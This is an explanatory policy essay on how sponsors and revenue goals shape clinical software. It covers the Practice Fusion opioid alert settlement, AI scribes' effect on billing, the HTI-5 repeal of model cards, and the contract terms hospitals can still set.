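An assistant can write accurate text and still influence care through its settings. These include its prompts (the standing instructions a vendor or hospital gives the model), the options it selects by default and the suggestions it shows a clinician. Whoever chooses them may want better care, more revenue or more sales for a sponsor. There is already one proven case of a sponsor paying for influence through record software.

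### The pain alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices its health record software for free and made its money from advertising and drug companies. In the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admitted taking payment from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) identifies the opioid maker as Purdue Pharma.

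Practice Fusion and the drug maker began talking in autumn 2013. They considered screening patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment but dropped the idea. By 2015 Practice Fusion was offering an alert to counter doctors' growing reluctance to prescribe high doses. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring the drug maker 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. They kept such estimates out of the written proposal and planned to explain them in person. The contract, which took effect in March 2016, stated that the project would follow national guidelines and that the drug maker would pay $959,700.

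The alert had three parts. The first asked the doctor to record a pain score. If a patient had repeated scores of four or more out of ten, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. The third asked the doctor to choose a treatment plan from a menu of nine options. One was opioid therapy, which listed short-acting and extended-release drugs together and was presented as equal to physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist. The drug maker's marketing staff had asked for extended-release drugs to be mentioned, and Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the request.

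The menu omitted the advice a doctor most needed, though nothing on it was false. In guidelines published that March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids and reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies had read the guidelines, but the menu still offered extended-release drugs for patients with moderate pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid.

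The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the drug maker that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's data also showed that these opioids were the least effective of the drug treatments it compared, with pain falling in only 39% of patients. One of the drug maker's lawyers considered pausing the programme, but it continued for more than two years.

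Doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison cannot isolate the alert's effect, because doctors who treat more pain would also have seen more alerts. Prictor cites court documents for an estimate of tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

According to Prictor, it is unclear how the scheme came to light. *Allscripts’ Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that federal prosecutors in Vermont first demanded documents in March 2017 and that a grand jury subpoena followed two years later. The alert therefore kept running for about two years after the investigation began. Doctors could not easily notice the problem because the alert carried no brand name. *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (Los Angeles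 Times, 2020) reports that a dermatologist who had used the software for five years did not recall seeing the alert.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, the civil part of the settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. It resolved allegations, without a finding of liability, that the company had obtained its federal certificate by misrepresenting customers' ability to export all their patients' records, and had later disabled the export feature. If the allegations were true, a practice that objected to the alert would have had to ask Practice Fusion for the data it needed to leave.

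The agreement required an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert in advance. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had failed to replace this organisation after it resigned, according to the Justice Department's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022). The company denied the allegation, paid $200,000 and accepted eleven more weeks of oversight.

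### From saving time to raising revenue

Hospitals usually pay for their software, so their own revenue is likely to be the strongest commercial influence on its settings. In the federal survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive models.

Scribe companies have moved in the same direction. American insurers pay for office visits by level of complexity, from 1 to 5, and pay more for a hospital stay if the patient has certain secondary diagnoses. A scribe that records more of a visit makes a higher level easier to justify, and some scribes also suggest billing codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, trace a shift in companies' sales pitch from saving doctors' time to increasing revenue. Basic transcription is becoming cheap, and Doximity, a professional network for doctors, gives its scribe away.

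Buyers' priorities have changed too. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026), Mac Boyter of KLAS described a hospital executive who first called scribes "magic" and now wants "coding uplift". Boyter added that chief financial officers want to see revenue or savings, however much clinicians like the tools.

### Better records or inflated bills

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), by Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, is the most careful single-site study. It covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. It compares physicians' billing before and after they got a scribe, and uses colleagues without one as a control group. The study measures billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. Scribe users billed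 1.81 more units a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates.

The UCSF study found increases of 5.8% in units and 2.8% in visits, so roughly half of the gain came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit. The study cannot show whether the higher billing per visit reflects extra services, more accurate coding or inflated claims. Physicians also chose whether to use the scribe, so the increases may partly reflect differences between those who used it and those who didn't.

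A study of five academic centres found a smaller effect. Clinicians with scribes brought in $167 more a month and saw about one extra patient every two weeks, Advisory Board reports. That is about $80 per extra visit, so the extra visits alone could explain the revenue. Individual health systems have reported much larger gains, and *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites one where monthly revenue rose by $1,004 per provider. Systems with striking results are more likely to publicise them, so the five-centre figure is a better guide for a typical hospital.

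Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group, Medicare's counting rules ended midway through the period, and most scribes were introduced near its end. Trilliant Health also found that doctors' offices across the country were already billing more complex visits by 2023, so scribes may have added to this trend but did not start it.

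The insurers' strongest evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. In hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer then audited a hospital group with extreme growth and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria.

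This is good evidence that some hospitals overcoded, but weak evidence that AI was responsible. Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing and public announcements, not from data on which hospitals used it. The fast-growing hospitals had started at about half the rate of the others, so part of the rise may have been catching up. Doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, and a count of transfusions would miss that treatment.

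The insurers' national association has since estimated that more complex coding cost its member plans $942 million between 2023 and 2025 (Emerson, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, 2026). About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). The estimate includes cost increases that AI may not have caused.

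Hospitals answer that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the standard measure of how ill inpatients are. It adds that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics and that coding guidelines have changed. The association points out that insurers profit from extra diagnoses when Medicare pays them more for sicker members. Hospitals and insurers therefore both have money at stake in how they read the figures.

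Investors, insurers and hospitals agree more in private. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told reporters that all three accept that scribes raise coding intensity. The institute's account of a workshop with these groups, *Administrative AI* (2026), argues that the increase raises spending even if every code is accurate. Accuracy still matters to the patient, because an unjustified diagnosis may enter the chart as well as the bill.

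Auditors could help settle the dispute by comparing recordings of what the doctor and patient said with the bill. Trilliant Health argues that the evidence for such audits already exists, but this is true only where hospitals keep it, and Goodman and Morgan believe that most hospitals delete their transcripts.

### How insurers respond

Insurers have begun to pay less for the highest-level visits. Dai and colleagues report that from October 2025 Cigna automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Such programmes cost a practice an average of $50 per affected visit, according to Advisory Board. The UCSF study found no increase in refused claims among scribe users, but its data ended in April 2025, before Cigna's change.

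The American Hospital Association objects that some insurers cut payments without reading the notes. If they do, the cuts also affect doctors who billed accurately and have no scribe. Daniel Polsky, who co-wrote the policy brief, expects well-resourced health systems to gain from the contest and small practices in poor areas to lose. A practice that avoided coding tools on principle could buy one to defend its existing income.

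### Advertising beside the answer

Clinical question-answering tools are a return to something closer to Practice Fusion's business model. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, is free to verified American clinicians and earns money from advertising, though this is not evidence that advertisers affect its answers. A visible advertisement is also different from a sponsored recommendation. In April 2014, a Practice Fusion employee warned a sales representative at the company that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a marketing banner did not.

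Sponsor influence would be harder to prove in a language model than it was in Practice Fusion's pain alert. Prosecutors could reproduce the alert's menu in a court document, and anyone could compare it with the guidelines. A language model has no fixed menu, and the influence might lie in its prompt or in which articles it retrieves. Researchers could test for it by asking the same clinical questions before, during and after an advertising campaign and counting how often the answers favour the sponsor's drug. They would need the company to disclose its sponsors and the dates of each campaign.

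### Switching off a setting that earns money

The same invented group of 1,000 physicians pays $2.4 million a year for an outside company's scribes. At the UCSF rate, the scribes bring in about $3 million a year. If half of that comes from billing more per visit, and the group switches off the code suggestions responsible for it, the scribes would bring in $1.5 million, which is $0.9 million less than they cost. The finance department would then have to find that money or cancel a tool that physicians like.

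If insurers have cut their rates in the meantime, the group's payments per visit would fall below what they were before it bought the scribes, because insurers set the new rates assuming that everyone codes more intensively. Dai and colleagues expect such cuts to cancel much of the early gain. They recommend that hospitals disable automatic acceptance of suggested diagnoses and billing codes, and judge products by clinical results instead of higher billing.

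The evidence that revenue-driven settings last is thin. Wisconsin physicians did not spend less time on notes after Medicare stopped rewarding long ones, and the pain alert ended only during a criminal investigation, but neither case involved a hospital trying to remove a profitable setting. Settings also do not always change behaviour. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a review of 32 articles, describes an alert that raised the share of opioid prescriptions that followed guidelines from 12% to 31% at an academic practice but had no such effect at a community health centre. Larger studies of scribes and spending, including a nationwide one led by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, may show how much money is involved.

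The answers to the four questions from the history of records are worse here than for the hourly click in Hawaii. A hospital that buys a revenue-raising setting gains from it, while patients, employers and taxpayers pay. With bad screens, the buyer was merely indifferent. Before buying, a committee can see a suggested code in a demonstration, but it cannot see the prompt behind the suggestion unless the vendor discloses it. Similarly, doctors could read the pain menu without knowing who had paid for it.

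Changing the setting later may take a minute if the vendor lets the hospital control it. But within a year or two, the scribe's funding, the hospital's budget and the rates it has negotiated with insurers can come to depend on the setting, making it hard to change. A hospital can keep the scribe's funding from depending on it by paying for the scribe out of its ordinary budget from the start and leaving any extra billing out of the business case.

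## Which decisions are still open at the end of 2026

Hospitals, vendors, regulators and courts can each still set some of these properties, but on different timetables. The history of electronic health records helps in judging how much time is left. In early 2003, Cedars-Sinai could switch off its ordering software because its doctors still knew how to work on paper. In 2012, about two in five hospitals had met the first subsidy criteria, several vendors were still competing, and hospitals would have received a new certification requirement as an ordinary upgrade. By 2018, almost every hospital had a system and Epic's covered nearly half of all beds, so an unhappy hospital could ask for a repair or pay for a migration.

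### The model card expires on 28 December

The nearest deadline concerns what vendors must disclose. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required certified record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show its users 31 "source attributes", together called a model card. These cover who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, known risks, training data, test performance and maintenance plan, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the card current.

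On 26 October 2026 ONC, the federal office that runs certification, finalised the HTI-5 rule, which ends these duties on 28 December. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39 intact (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The December 2025 proposal would have removed 34.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Thomas Keane, the National Coordinator, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

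Most of the public comments on this point opposed the repeal. Some replied that the cards mainly served the committees that buy and supervise these tools, not bedside clinicians. Nonalgorithmic adds that the FDA does not review many of the decision-support tools inside the record. The anti-discrimination rule doesn't fill the gap either, because it requires hospitals and other providers to look for bias in their tools whether or not the vendor discloses how it built them.

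The critics have the stronger argument, partly because ONC accepted a similar one elsewhere in the same rule. ONC had planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after small and rural hospitals objected that they lacked the bargaining power to get those features written into a contract. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, defends the distinction on the grounds that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, whereas the market can decide how a vendor explains its AI. But a small hospital can't easily verify what data a model was trained on either, and it has no more bargaining power over AI than over encryption.

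The cards' benefits were limited, though. A card for Epic's first sepsis model would have carried Epic's own accuracy figures, which Michigan's researchers later found to be too high. It would still have helped a committee by showing the company's claim and the definition of sepsis behind it, so that someone could check them before the alerts began. The requirement covered tools that predict, classify or recommend, so it probably never applied to a scribe that only drafts notes.

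The financial case is hard to assess. ONC expects the whole rule to save developers $108.1 million a year, which has a present value of about $1.55 billion at a 7% discount rate if the savings continue indefinitely. These figures combine all the removals and revisions, so they don't show what the model cards cost.

Until the repeal takes effect, a hospital can save a copy of every card its software displays. After that, vendors may stop displaying or updating the cards. ONC could restore the requirement, but it would have to be willing to reverse its own decision, and HTI-5 took ten months to go from proposal to final text.

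### Usability tests become a declaration

The "safety-enhanced design" criterion required vendors to test safety-related functions on users and report the results. It matters for assistants because HTI-1 was meant to extend it to decision-support tools, as a Federal Register correction (2024) makes clear. ONC's *HTI 5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) listed the criterion for removal as soon as the final rule took effect. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued that most vendors had adopted the underlying practices, that few people used the published results, and that the administrative cost was no longer justified.

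The criterion remains in a weaker form. Gayed reports that vendors will attest to their design process instead of running the laboratory tests of finished products that the rule used to require. Pennic likewise reports that ONC kept its baseline requirements for usability and quality management.

An attestation is a weaker safeguard than a filed test report because outsiders cannot check it. Ratwani's team needed the vendors' filed reports to show in 2015 that many of them had tested with too few users. If vendors stop filing reports, nobody can repeat that study on the screens where doctors review an assistant's drafts. One research team was enough to expose the problem, though ONC is probably right that few people used the results.

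The old tests also measured the wrong thing for an assistant. They checked whether users could complete a task, such as ordering a drug, but the main risk with a drafted note is that the user finishes the task easily and misses an error. A useful test would plant errors in drafts and count how many the participants caught, as Biro's team did. ONC could still add such a test to the criterion. It would reach most hospitals through their record vendor, as a usability standard would have done in 2012, but it would miss scribes from companies that hold no certificate.

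HTI-5 also ends the annual plans for testing certified software in real use, and limits the reporting of results to the interfaces other programs use to request data. It does not change the ban on gag clauses. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, does not list the ban among the conditions on developers that it amends. A doctor can therefore still show colleagues a screenshot of a wrong note that a certified product has drafted. A hospital that buys its scribe from an uncertified start-up needs a contract clause to secure the same freedom.

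### Who may connect to the record

ONC postponed the decision that matters most for competition between assistants. The ban on information blocking has exceptions that let a vendor, in some cases, refuse a request for data or limit how it responds. One protects a vendor that supplies data in a manner the two sides have agreed. ONC suspected that some companies were using this exception to defend terms it was never meant to cover. Its proposal, summarised in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would state that the exception does not protect contracts that are priced above or below the market rate, offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis or unconscionable. The proposal would also narrow the exception for requests that a vendor calls infeasible, and clarify how the ban applies to automated access and AI.

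These changes would have strengthened the position of a company whose assistant needs data from a competitor's record system. ONC left them out of the final rule but did not give up on them. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the decision as delayed. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the delay and said it would allow time for further consideration. That response suggests that the changes would have hurt its members in some way, but it doesn't show that they were well drafted.

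ONC's rule also describes a future programme built on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard way for one program to request health data from another. ONC wants these connections to "move beyond read-only interactions", and mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking language models to outside sources of data. For outside assistants, the most important open question is whether certification will require record software to accept drafts and proposed orders from any tool the hospital approves. OpenAI's plugin can retrieve a potassium result from Epic, but Epic's own scribe can also queue the next test. With such a requirement, a hospital could change its assistant without losing functions. The three researchers who criticised Epic's dominance in *JAMA* want policies that would make outside tools easier to connect, and this requirement would do much to achieve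 that.

Write access is also riskier than read access, because a faulty program that can write to a chart may alter a medication list that every later clinician relies on, while one that can only read the chart gives one doctor a wrong answer. A sensible rule would let outside tools submit drafts for signature on the same terms as the vendor's own tools, and would require a record of which tool wrote what. ONC has not published a date for a proposal.

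Courts may act sooner. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe two federal antitrust suits against Epic, filed in 2024 and 2025. Particle Health alleges that Epic made it commercially impossible for rivals to reach patient records stored in Epic's systems. CureIS, which sells administrative software for managed care, alleges that Epic requires customers to use Epic products wherever they exist. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed some of Particle's claims but let its central antitrust claims proceed. Both cases were still active in March 2026. Texas's attorney general brought a third suit in December 2025, accusing Epic of monopolising the market and restricting parents' access to their children's records. Epic disputes the allegations.

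The CureIS claim matters most for assistants. Most executives in Redesign Health's survey called their organisations "Epic-first". If CureIS proves its case, some of that preference was a condition of doing business with Epic. If it fails, the preference will still keep competitors out, and an antitrust court cannot order hospitals to change it. A settlement would bind only Epic and CureIS, just as the government's settlement with eClinicalWorks did not bind any other vendor.

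Abulibdeh and colleagues propose stronger remedies, including structural separation, which could mean splitting a vendor's record business from its business selling tools that work with the records. They also suggest regulating record systems as public utilities. Either would end the vendor's advantage in selling assistants, but clinicians would lose some of the integration they value. Neither looks likely soon, because the national regulator has just cut its requirements for vendors.

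### Rules that rely on the signature

ONC's argument that the FDA should oversee algorithms depends on which ones the FDA regulates. In the Cures Act, Congress excluded software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device if it analyses no images or signals, works with ordinary medical information, supports a professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

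The FDA's 2022 guidance on that test treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. In January 2026 the agency revised this and said it did not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An assistant that proposes a potassium test after a doctor raises the dose of a diuretic, and shows why, would probably escape review, as would a tool that answers a clinical question and cites its sources. A scribe or chart summary that recommends nothing is even less likely to face review. Software that reads scans is still subject to the device rules, and a chatbot that advises patients directly cannot use this exclusion, which covers only software for professionals.

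The legal exclusion depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. The physicians in Biro's experiment could, and they still sent at least a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. The exclusion therefore covers the situation in which automation bias causes harm. The FDA can reasonably answer that reviewing every scribe before every update would be slow and might keep hospitals on worse versions for longer. It could instead ask developers for evidence of how often users catch errors. The agency can revise its guidance without Congress, and it replaced the 2022 version after little more than three years.

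State laws also rely on clinicians to review what AI writes. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients they are using it. These laws are useful because they make clear who is responsible, but they provide no way to tell whether a review took ten seconds or two minutes. A legislature could change that by asking hospitals to measure how many errors their clinicians miss, but hospitals would fear creating evidence that patients' lawyers could use, which is also why they delete transcripts.

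The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, is better placed to ask for measurement. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance tells hospitals to set up governance for AI, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them after installation, and report safety events to an independent body in a form that doesn't identify the hospital. Shared reporting is close to what the national safety centre would have provided if Congress had funded it a decade ago. But the guidance is voluntary, as is a certification the two organisations announced, and hospitals with safety events to report have the least reason to take part. The Joint Commission could turn parts of the guidance into accreditation standards, which hospitals take seriously because accreditation is their usual route to Medicare payment.

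Europe has chosen stricter rules that take effect later. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs and to let the people supervising them understand the systems' limits and people's tendency to rely on them too much. Organisations that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These records would give a hospital much of what it needs to investigate a faulty update. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices. By August 2028, many European hospitals will have used assistants for several years, and vendors whose products don't keep logs will have to add logging to software already in use. A scribe that only writes notes may fall outside the high-risk category.

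The European Health Data Space requires record vendors to prove that their products exchange data before selling them. If an assistant is a high-risk AI system and its supplier claims that it works with record systems, the supplier must also show that it meets the exchange requirements. These rules make both the record and the assistant easier to replace, and the first deadline falls in 2027.

### What a hospital can still put in a contract

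With so much postponed or voluntary, the purchase contract is where most American hospitals can still make decisions this year. Nonalgorithmic advises them to make the 31 attributes a contract term and to require a new set with every model update. It also notes that no federal rule will now require developers to keep monitoring a predictive tool's performance, so hospitals have to do it themselves or pay someone else to.

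Medicare's WISeR pilot shows what monitoring AI can reveal. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%, approving 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The companies earn part of their fee from the savings on denials, which is the kind of fact a model card would have disclosed. The approval figures are public because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for them. A hospital can learn similar things about an assistant by logging how often its doctors correct it.

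Other contract terms address problems that earlier buyers had. A hospital can require advance notice of model changes and the right to stay on the old version while it compares the two. It can reserve the right to keep a small random sample of transcripts and show them to outside reviewers. For any suggestion that affects billing or treatment, it can insist on the right to see the prompt, know whether a third party paid for the suggestion, and turn the suggestion off. If its staff build agents on the vendor's platform, it can ask to export the agents' instructions in readable form. The export wouldn't make an agent run elsewhere, but staff wouldn't have to reconstruct from memory what the agent did.

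A hospital can also refuse a hold-harmless clause for faults it cannot correct. Record vendors kept those clauses because one hospital's refusal did them little harm, and the same will happen with assistants if hospitals negotiate alone. The small hospitals that told ONC they had no bargaining power could buy jointly, or adopt a common set of terms written by a larger group. A start-up that needs its third customer may agree to all the terms. Epic has less reason to agree, particularly once a customer has paid a single price for the whole suite.

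### 2003, 2012 or 2018

The table lists the properties alongside the three dates. Its entries are judgements based on one industry's history, and individual hospitals may be ahead or behind.

| Property | Who can decide next | When | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an assistant at all | The hospital and each clinician | Any time | 2003 |
| Design of the review step | The hospital for templates, the vendor for links and marks | Any release | 2012 |
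| Keeping a sample of recordings and drafts | The hospital's lawyers and privacy staff | Any time, for future visits only | 2012 |
| Logs, notice of updates, earlier versions and outside monitoring | The hospital and the vendor | Signing or renewal | 2012, or 2018 inside a suite |
| Information about the model | The vendor, unless a contract requires it | 28 December 2026 | 2012 |
| Usability tests | ONC | Its next rule, undated | 2012 |
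| Settings that raise revenue | The hospital's managers | The next budget | 2012, or 2018 once the budget relies on them |
| Outside assistants' access to the record | ONC, the courts and Epic | Undated | 2018 |

Withdrawing a clinical AI assistant is still as easy as withdrawal was at Cedars-Sinai, because clinicians remember how to write notes. Wisconsin has already begun to lose that option because its budget depends on the savings from letting human scribes go.

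For most of the other properties, the market for clinical AI assistants resembles the market for electronic health records in 2012. Enough hospitals have bought the products for their faults to be visible, and several suppliers are still competing for customers. In 2012 the government could have used certification to require better screens from every supplier at once. Later administrations have chosen to require less, so each hospital has to negotiate for improvements that a rule could have given to all of them. The market is also moving faster now. The records market took six years after 2012 to become highly concentrated, while Epic's scribe reached more than 70 specialties within six months of its release.

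Access to the record is furthest along because it depends on a market that has already settled. Epic decides what a hospital's scribe can do, whichever scribe the hospital chooses. The postponed information-blocking changes are therefore more valuable than any contract clause about a single product, since they would apply to every vendor and still help a hospital that signed a poor contract in 2026.
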